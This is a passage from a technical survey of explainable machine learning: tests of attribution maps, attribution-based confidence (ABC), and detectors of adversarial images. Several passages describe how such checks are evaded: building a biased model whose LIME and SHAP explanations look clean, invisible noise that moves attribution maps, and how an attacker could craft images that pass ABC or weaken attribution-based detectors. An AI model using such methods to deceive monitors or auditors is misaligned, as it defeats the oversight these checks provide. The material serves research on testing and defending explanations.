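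Engineers can reduce the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They can require only that the decision survives small changes to the free features. This suits images, where a guarantee against every possible set of pixel values might require fixing most of the picture. Or they can check sufficiency against a sample of inputs instead of all of them, which is weaker than a proof because it shows only that no case in the sample contradicts the set. Létoffé and colleagues used samples for their comparison, including for the network that reads digits, where nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image on average and SHAP took 281.

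Even the sampled version takes 49 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car's camera. A lender could still use it when an applicant contests a refusal. The guarantee would then apply to how the model uses the applicant's data, even if the data contains mistakes.

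## Testing explanations on models whose reasons are known

A tester can't tell whether an attribution is right without knowing what the model relied on, and nobody knows that for an ordinary neural network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The centre sees many more cancers and prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, so the network may have learned to look for the timestamp instead of for tumours. An attribution map that highlights the timestamp is correct only if the network uses the timestamp, which is what the tester was using the map to find out.

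To test attribution methods, researchers build models whose reasons they know. Some destroy what a network has learned and check that its attributions change. Others plant a clue that the network has to use and check that the attributions highlight it.

### Why ordinary models provide no answer key

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a model may classify birds partly by their background, so scoring a map by how much of it falls on the bird can penalize a correct map. Human approval doesn't show that a map is correct either. SmoothGrad became popular because its maps are less noisy than plain gradients, but Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth.

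The most common automatic test scores an attribution using the model's own output. In the insertion test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image, restores pixels in order of their attribution, and averages the model's probability for the class along the way. The deletion test removes the pixels in the same order. Both tests can give a correct attribution a poor score. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job or a high income, and an applicant has both. Removing whichever comes first doesn't change the decision, so the deletion test counts it as irrelevant.

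A high insertion score can also come from a computation the model did not use for the original image. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), Zhang and McMillan searched directly for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. They then switched off the network's internal channels, most important first, until its probability for the original prediction had halved. About 80% of the insertion score remained, so the restored pixels were mostly producing the original prediction through a different computation. Ordinary attribution methods do not optimise this score, so their maps may not have the same fault, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

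### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of saliency maps (attributions for images) that don't require knowing the model's reasons. The reasoning is that a map that stays the same when the model changes can't be explaining the model.

The weight test replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained on photographs of everyday objects, with random ones. It worked from the output down to the input in 17 steps, comparing the map with the original after each step. Other versions of the test scrambled single layers or used small networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing. The label test trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network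 trained on the true labels.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After scrambling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients | Signs changed, outline of the object stayed | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed | Map still covered most of the digit |

GradCAM makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that produces sharp, attractive pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Guided GradCAM combines the two, and its maps also hardly changed when the weights did.

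The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the maps keep their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Without signs, it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several steps. This happens because the formula multiplies the averaged gradients by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, that factor makes a white digit on a black background show up in the map even if the gradients are random. A monitor that discards the signs, as many heat maps do, would therefore track the picture as much as the model.

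Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. They looked very similar. Someone who expects the model to rely on the bird in an image will probably find an outline of the bird convincing.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could explain why guided backpropagation failed. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained network should. Correct maps for the two networks can therefore look the same.

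They designed tasks that separate the two. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that a method that fails the original test can still be sensitive to the model.

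The way testers compare maps is also open to criticism. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. For two maps $A$ and $B$ it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that returned fresh noise every time would pass with nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

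Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful attribution map should partly survive when a network's top layers are scrambled. The lower layers stay intact, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful method must give the lake a low attribution before and after scrambling. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past some layers, scrambling one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. The researchers also covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. In this test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking in the weight test.

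The choice of similarity measure can decide the result of the weight test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the test to the SplitLRP method by scrambling the last three layers of a network. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, which suggests that the maps had not changed, but their structural similarity (SSIM) was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

These critics object to ranking methods by how much the maps change, though none of them defends a method that ignores the model. Sarpong and Commey observe that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task. To check whether a map highlights the right part of the input, a tester has to know which part that is.

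### Planting a clue the model must use

A model trained on images with a watermark added to one class may still classify by the original objects, so adding the watermark does not establish what the model uses. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. A network could reach high accuracy from the animals alone or from the background alone, so the claim behind the benchmark, that a correct attribution map must show the background, was wrong.

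Their own procedure removes the alternative:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, otherwise flip it. A model that looks only at the birds can now expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for $r = 0.5$.
2. Alter every image with the new label "positive", for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours.
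3. Train a network. If it is right more than 95% of the time on new images, it must be using the alteration.
4. Measure what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls in the altered region. It should be close to 100%.

Researchers trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% passed the accuracy threshold. SHAP did best of five methods, which included LIME, gradients and GradCAM. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image, where random attribution would have put 40%. SHAP thus found part of the real reason, but nearly a third of its attribution went to pixels that carried almost no information about the label.

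The methods often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence was the reason for a negative decision. This is a problem for refusals and all-clear diagnoses, which often depend on something missing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry inside a language model. It tests whether SHAP picks out the internal features changed by a small edit, using 100 pairs of texts that differ only by such an edit. The AUROC was 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for removals, which is barely better than guessing.

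Experiments on text models also show that attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, are poor attributions. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The network learned to use the articles and was over 97% accurate. In that run, the articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

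Before explaining a real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training one that must use a known feature and checking that the planned method finds it. This takes little effort, but a method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtler clue. Only SHAP improved consistently as the alterations became more visible, and only on watermarks. It was therefore weaker on faint watermarks, which people are most likely to miss.

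### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these tests the researcher knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't have that knowledge. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds, and planted a shortcut in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes switched the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. For normal networks, this rate had to be below 10%.

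The table gives the similarity, by SSIM, between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the images contain the tag, but only half of the columns are for networks that use it:

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
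| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag in networks that use it, but they highlight it nearly as much in networks that ignore it, and for dogs the plain gradient highlights it slightly more in those networks. A user who sees a bright tag on the map therefore learns little about whether the network relies on it. Testing only networks that use the tag would have missed this problem. The methods also did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even to researchers who knew about it.

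A user who doesn't know what the shortcut is may have only images without it. The researchers used such images to compare maps from the two kinds of network. For hands, the guided backpropagation maps had a similarity of 0.75, so a user would see little wrong. The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is a visible difference. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and two networks may differ for other reasons.

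Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known shortcut, against 1.000 for perfect maps. They instead tested whether a classifier could tell from a single map whether the network that produced it relied on a shortcut. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and trained the classifier on maps from 70 of each. On maps from the remaining 60 networks, it was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

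The classifier was 84% to 90% accurate even on images without the shortcut, provided they came from the planted class. So the maps contained information about hidden shortcuts that people often can't see. This is encouraging for automatic monitors, but the classifier had been trained on maps from networks with the same shortcut, and anyone who could supply such training examples would already know what to look for.

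A more recent approach avoids this by looking for unusual decisions within one model. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that receive an image and a text. Their method searches for a similar image and text that would change the decision. It then restores the original image, the original text or both to measure how much the image, the text and their combination each contribute. It flags an input if these three numbers are far from those of the training cases.

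The researchers planted a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-ray studies and trained a network to use it as a sign of abnormality. Flagging unusual contributions detected reliance on the marker with an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC was 0.987 on a set of digits where a tiny corner mark revealed the class in 2% of cases. These are the best detection results among the tests described here, but they depend on the shortcut being rare. If a third of the X-rays had the marker, relying on it would look normal. The AUROC also measures how well the method detects use of the shortcut, not errors, and a network that follows an accurate marker gives the right answer.

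### Credit for inputs that carry no information

A model can correctly use an input that by itself carries no information about the answer. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus the hum of a fan, and another records only the hum. To measure the voice, a model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the voice is 3 and the hum is 2, the readings are 5 and 2, and the output is 5 − 2 = 3. With a baseline of silence, integrated gradients gives the first microphone 5 and the second −2, even though the second reading alone carries no information about the voice.

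A suppressor variable is an input that is statistically unrelated to the answer but helps a model predict it by cancelling noise in another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the answer, and many popular methods do badly by that standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas that show why several methods cannot assign a suppressor zero importance when the inputs are correlated. Keeping only the top-ranked features usually doesn't help, since the suppressor may be among them.

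Whether this is an error depends on what the attribution is for. If someone unplugged the second microphone, the output would jump from 3 to 5, so the model does use it and the attribution is faithful. But it would be a mistake to infer that the second microphone's signal contains evidence of a voice. A doctor who looks for signs of disease in a highlighted region could make the same mistake.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a correction called PatternLocal. It fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that model's output in nearby training cases. Suppose a model isolates a voice by subtracting the hum picked up by a second microphone. The hum doesn't vary with the voice, so PatternLocal gives the second microphone a score of zero. This loses some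 information about the model, because an engineer who saw the zero wouldn't know that unplugging the second microphone matters. The method also needs enough similar training cases, and images in which the same position means the same thing, as in brain scans.

In XAI-TRIS, the standard benchmark for this problem, networks learn to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels beside the shape can help the network remove noise from the shape. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested 16 methods and found that a smaller share of the top-ranked pixels tended to fall on the shape when the background was correlated. Removing the correlations from the data before training helped some methods much more than others. PatternLocal generally did better than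 other attribution methods on this benchmark, but simple edge detectors, which are suited to the blocks' sharp edges, matched or beat it when the blocks could appear anywhere in correlated noise.

Edges may explain some well-known successes too. Researchers have often cited an attribution map that exposed a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses as proof that attributions reveal shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with a faint watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, some with it on half of each, and some without it. The first group used the watermark, since their AUROC for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer correlated with the animal.

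The researchers then measured how much attribution fell on the watermarked area, using integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP and three other attribution methods. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in this amount, while whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with an animal explained at most 3%. The attribution was also much lower when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, although the pictures looked the same.

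Some of the attribution to the watermark may be faithful. Networks that had never seen a watermark performed slightly worse when one appeared, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so it must have affected their scores. Networks trained with the watermark on half of the images of each animal give stronger evidence of unfaithful attribution, because it hardly affected their accuracy, though they may have used the watermark's pixels to correct for its effect. Whatever the cause, an alarm for attributions that fall on a watermark would go off for nearly any image that has one, even if the network had not learned the shortcut.

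### What disagreement between methods means

Explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most to a real model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which compared six methods on four datasets. The data scientists they studied often chose between the conflicting explanations by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

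Many such disagreements involve no error. For the loan applicant who has a job but a low income, the job has an influence of 0 when it is tested alone, but its Shapley value is 1/8. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things. Two SHAP explanations that use different references can also differ without either being wrong.

If two calculations are supposed to estimate the same quantity, such as two runs of LIME with the same settings, disagreement means at least one is in error. A planted clue can also show which of two attribution methods is wrong. If the clue is the only informative region, and one method puts most of its attribution there while the other puts it elsewhere, the second has missed the reason for the prediction.

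Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. All five maps in the cats-and-dogs experiment highlighted the watermark for networks that had never trained on it, and so did an edge detector. A monitor that raises an alarm only when several methods agree could therefore repeat a shared mistake. A better approach is to first choose the question the explanation should answer and the reference it should use, then check the result by changing the input and running the model again.

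### Whether explanations help people reject a bad model

In the husky study, most of the students who had trusted the bad classifier stopped trusting it once LIME showed them the snow, but that flaw was easy to recognise. The 2022 paper on unknown shortcuts included a harder test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut, and others did not. The median ratings for the classifier that did rely on one were:

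| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only enough to give a rating of 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who had been warned and saw TCAV, which tests whether a concept that a person chooses affects the class, clearly rejected the bad classifier. Someone has to name the concept before TCAV can test it, so it could not have helped unless someone already suspected what was wrong.

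Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased; one favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

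| AI help | Change in clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians were qualified to judge the cases and had the patients' details, so lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the result. When a system defers doubtful cases to a clinician, adding a heat map may not make the clinician notice a bad recommendation.

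Results from other fields are similarly discouraging on average. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The average covers many tasks and forms of explanation, so some designs may still help.

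### Explanations from an uncooperative developer

All these tests assume that the developer wants the explanation to be accurate. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer who does not can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations do not reveal the bias. Even when nobody intends to deceive, two models can have the same attributions but respond very differently to a change in the input, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved in their impossibility theorem.

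Outside attackers can also manipulate explanations. Gan and colleagues show an attack in which noise too faint to see leaves the network's prediction of "abacus" unchanged but moves the highlighted region to an unrelated part of the image. A monitor that judges decisions by whether their maps look plausible could then raise a false alarm on a correct decision, or miss a bad one if the attacker made its map look normal.

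A regulator therefore can't rule out discrimination by a lender's model just because its LIME or SHAP reports look clean, and a runtime check on the same attributions wouldn't catch the discrimination either. The regulator needs to run the model on cases it chooses and compare the model's decisions for different groups. It also needs to confirm that the model it tested is the one the lender uses.

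## Attribution-based confidence: masking the inputs that mattered most

Attribution-based confidence (ABC) scores a single decision from 0 to 1. The method alters copies of the input, mostly at features with strong attributions, and the score is the share of copies that keep the original label. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks. It requires no training data, no second network and no labelled cases for tuning. The poster *Attribution-Based Confidence (ABC) for Deep Learning Models* (Jha, 2019) describes the intended use, in which the controller of a physical system considers both the network's output and its confidence.

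### Computing the score

1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every feature for the predicted class, for example with integrated gradients and a black image as the baseline.
2. Divide each attribution by the feature's value $x_j$, and scale the results so that they sum to 1:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

3. Make $S$ copies of the input. In each copy, choose features with probability $P_j$ and reset them to the baseline.
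4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original label.

Take an imaginary network that sees images of four pixels, computes the score $5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$, and answers "toaster" if the score exceeds 4. Image A has brightnesses of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and a score of 6. Image B has brightnesses of 0.4, 1, 1 and 1, and a score of 7. For a weighted sum, a pixel's attribution is its weight times its brightness. Dividing by the brightness gives back the weight, so the probabilities are the same for both images:

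| Pixel | Chance of a reset | A: attribution | A: score after reset | B: attribution | B: score after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 1 | 6 |

If each copy resets one pixel, about half of A's copies lose the label, so its ABC is 0.5. All of B's copies keep it, so its ABC is 1.

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the published algorithm resets only one feature per copy on average. In a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels, that would rarely change the label. The paper's illustration shows the top 0.2% and 4% of attributions masked (the poster gives 0.4% for the second figure), so the experiments presumably reset many pixels at once. The paper also doesn't state $S$, which makes its results hard to reproduce.

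### Why a bad decision might rest on few pixels

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered to make a classifier err. The alteration may be too faint to see, or it may be an adversarial patch, a visible sticker that an attacker can print and place in the scene. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper, shows a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. When a banana patch is added, the network labels the photograph "banana", and most of the pixels with the highest attributions are in the patch. Masking those pixels removes the reason for the wrong label, and the label changes. The clean photograph keeps its label when its own highest-attribution pixels are masked, because the rest of the boat still supports it.

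ABC therefore measures how much spare evidence a decision has, not whether the decision is right. Under the lender's rule that requires both a job and a high income, every approved applicant has an ABC of 0. If either condition is enough, an applicant with both has an ABC of 1. A correct diagnosis that depends on one small tumour could have a low ABC, while a classifier that answers "wolf" because of a large area of snow could have a high one.

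The method also relies on attributions being concentrated in a few features, since otherwise it would have to mask a large part of the image to change anything. Jha and his co-workers plot attributions for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and find that a few features have far higher values than the rest. In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one reviewer disagreed, saying that integrated gradients maps for ImageNet don't look sparse.

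### The derivation and its gaps

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives

$$\frac{A_j(x)}{x_j} = \int_0^1 \partial_j F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's score for the class. The ratio is exactly the average slope of the score for feature $j$ on the way from black to the input. The paper's theorem goes further and says that the ratio approximates the slope near the input itself, which would show how easily a small change in the feature moves the score. To get there, Jha and colleagues differentiate the attribution:

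$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_j} = \int_0^1 \partial_j F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha + x_j\int_0^1 \alpha\,\partial_j^2 F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

They drop the second term because they assume attributions are mainly linear. They also treat the left-hand side as the slope of the score, which ignores how the feature affects other features' attributions.

That omission matters even for a simple product of job and income, $F = x_1x_2$. For an applicant with both inputs at 1, the job's attribution is 1/2, so the ratio of attribution to input is 1/2, but the slope of $F$ with respect to the job is 1. The dropped second-order term is zero here, so the missing half comes from the job's effect on the income's attribution.

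A reviewer also objected that integrated gradients can give credit to a feature whose slope at the input has levelled off to zero, so the ratio cannot in general approximate that slope. The reviewer thought the method didn't need the theorem, and this seems right, because the method only needs the label to usually stay the same when low-attribution features change.

Dividing by the feature's value also causes a more practical problem. ABC resets a feature to the baseline, and in a weighted sum this lowers the score by $A_j$, not by $A_j/x_j$. In image B, resetting any of the first three pixels lowers the score by 2, yet the algorithm picks the first pixel two and a half times as often because it is dim. The algorithm may reset very dim pixels in many of the copies without changing the label, which raises the confidence.

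For a black pixel, the attribution and the value are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. A programmer has to add a rule for this case, but no rule makes the pixel testable, because resetting it to black changes nothing. So ABC can't check a decision that depends on dark gaps, such as those that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The reviewer suggested averaging over several baselines, which would help because few pixels would match all of them.

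### Rotated digits, clothes and letters

The first experiments used a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As the researchers rotated the digits from 0 to 50 degrees, accuracy fell and so did ABC. They then showed the network pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and of letters in many typefaces (notMNIST), for which no digit is a correct answer. ABC was above 0.85 for:

- 70% of the ordinary digits
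- 26% of the letters
- 19% of the clothes

A monitor that deferred everything below 0.85 would catch 81% of the clothes and 74% of the letters. It would also defer 30% of ordinary digits, nearly all of which a network of this kind classifies correctly. That is a high rate of unnecessary deferral, given how different digits look from clothes. Of the attribution methods tested, Deep SHAP did slightly better than integrated gradients on these images, and plain gradients did worst.

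### Adversarial images and patches

For adversarial images, the main paper only plots how ABC is distributed. The workshop paper has numbers, but for a simpler check that masks the highest positive attributions all at once and sees whether the label changes:

| Images | Attributions masked | Clean images that changed label | Attacked images that changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four attacks | Top 20% | 19% | 53–72% |
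| Photographs, FGSM and PGD attacks | Top 0.4% | 33% | 71–76% |
| Photographs, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks | Top 0.4% | 33% | 95–97% |
| Photographs with a banana patch | Top 0.4% | 33% | 99.71% |
| Photographs with a toaster patch | Top 0.4% | 33% | 98.14% |
| Photographs with a baseball patch | Top 0.4% | 33% | 99.20% |

The patch results count only successful attacks, which numbered 347, 376 and 747 in three sets of 1,000 attempts. The check missed 14 of these 1,470 images. But if one photograph in a thousand had a patch, the check would raise about 330 false alarms for every true one.

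The high rates for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner may be partly due to how these attacks work. Both look for the smallest change that alters the label, which can leave the image so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any disturbance moves it back across. The network's output probability may also be low for such images, but neither paper reports how many of them a threshold on that probability would catch at the same false-alarm rate.

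### Calibrated confidence and the reviewers' requests

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the decisions that get a score of 0.8 are correct. Raw output probabilities of modern networks are often too high. Platt scaling corrects them by fitting a small model to the network's outputs on labelled cases held back from training. ABC has no such correction, so an ABC of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right.

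The reviewers asked for a comparison with calibrated probabilities, an AUROC for identifying misclassified images, and the gain in accuracy from abstaining on the least confident ones. The published paper makes the comparison only in a plot of the two scores' distributions for digits rotated by 50 degrees, and it gives neither the AUROC nor the gain in accuracy. One reviewer was still not convinced after reading the researchers' reply that ABC did better than Platt scaling. Jha and his co-workers had argued that ABC needs no labelled cases, but the reviewer answered that people who train networks nearly always have some. The reviewer also wanted to see the two scores combined. ABC has a clearer advantage for someone who receives a trained network from a vendor but no data.

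### Detectors that look for unusual attributions

Other methods inspect the attributions themselves instead of masking the features they point to. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) computes leave-one-out attributions, which measure how much blanking a single pixel lowers the predicted probability. The paper reports that these values are more spread out in adversarial images, and it measures the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The full method also measures the spread for neurons in the network's middle layers and combines the results with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural images.

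On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ML-LOO detected Carlini–Wagner attacks with an AUROC of 0.995. At a 1% false-alarm rate it detected 86% of them, compared with 57% for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. But an attacker can choose how confident the network should be in the wrong answer. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on attacks with mixed confidence levels, ML-LOO's AUROC fell to 0.840, and it was 0.711 on the low-confidence attacks alone. The three rival detectors scored 0.62 to 0.65 on the mixed attacks.

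Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, calculate SHAP values for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer. For their CIFAR-10 network, this gives a "signature" of 640 numbers, one for each of 64 neurons in each of ten classes. A second network, trained on signatures of normal and adversarial images, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The results were almost the same for types of attack left out of training, so the detector had learned more than how to recognize particular attacks. They left testing against attacks designed to evade the detector to future work.

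Both methods learn from examples of attacks. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, tested what remains without that help. They compared the spread of integrated gradients attributions with MagNet, which tries to reconstruct the image and flags large errors, and with their own method, PASA. PASA adds random noise to the image and measures how much the network's raw scores and its attributions change. The table gives the average AUROC over several attacks, with two networks each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

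| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of attributions | 0.90 | 0.51 and 0.61 | 0.45 and 0.47 |
| MagNet | 0.94 | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.34 and 0.35 |
| PASA | 0.83 | 0.80 and 0.93 | 0.87 and 0.79 |

The spread of attributions works on digits and is close to useless on photographs. PASA does much better, though its noise level was chosen by testing on adversarial images. When its two measurements were tested separately on one CIFAR-10 network, the change in raw scores, which needs no attributions, did better than the change in attributions. On the other CIFAR-10 network, the change in attributions did better and was nearly as good alone as the combination. On ImageNet, the combination clearly beat either measurement alone. This is some of the best evidence that attributions can add to a signal that takes less computation.

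### Ordinary detectors on the same problems

Ordinary signals leave room for improvement on recent benchmarks. *TriScore* (2026) tested a modern image network on adversarial ImageNet photographs from ten attacks. The output probability had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. The energy score, which combines the raw scores of all classes, reached 0.66 to 0.73, and a detector based on the nearest training examples reached 0.54 to 0.63. PASA's averages on ImageNet are higher, but the networks and attacks were different, so the figures don't show whether PASA is better.

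For unfamiliar images, results vary with the dataset. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that the output probability has an AUROC of about 0.88 to 0.91 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 to 0.80 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The paper's own method, which measures how the output varies under small changes to the network's weights, was competitive but did not beat the best existing detectors. Li and colleagues report that an output-probability threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over many networks and datasets.

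*GAIA* improves on that measure by using the gradients inside the network from which attribution maps are built. Many of these gradients are exactly zero for familiar images, and far fewer are for unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the output probability let through 50.6% of unfamiliar images on average, and the energy score let through 39.8%. *GAIA* (2023) reports reducing this error rate by 23.10% on CIFAR-10 and 45.41% on CIFAR-100 compared with advanced earlier detectors. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) used the number of pixels in a formally proven explanation to tell handwritten digits from road signs and everyday photographs. This separated them better than the output probability did, although the task is an easy one.

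### Is it harder to fool the model and its confidence together?

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can manipulate attributions, but write that attacking a model and its confidence measure is harder than attacking the model alone. This must be true in one sense, because every image that fools both also fools the model, so the attacker has fewer images to choose from. But the paper doesn't show how much harder it is, since it has no experiment with an attacker who knows about ABC.

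Such an attacker would only need the wrong label to survive the masking. The attributions would not have to look normal, because ABC never compares them with anything. The attacker could try including masked copies in the search and spreading the change over many pixels, so that no small group of them decides the label. A reviewer warned that an attacker who accounts for integrated gradients could get high confidence scores for adversarial images. Later work, including that of Bhusal and colleagues, found that attackers who know how an attribution-based detector works can weaken it considerably, though this takes more computation.

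### The cost of each decision

ABC needs one set of attributions and one further run of the network for each of the $S$ copies. With 20 steps for integrated gradients and 100 copies, this adds about 120 runs, 20 of which also need a backward pass. Using fewer copies makes the score noisier. If the true share is 0.85, an estimate from 100 copies will usually lie between 0.78 and 0.92, and an estimate from 1,000 copies will usually lie between 0.83 and 0.87.

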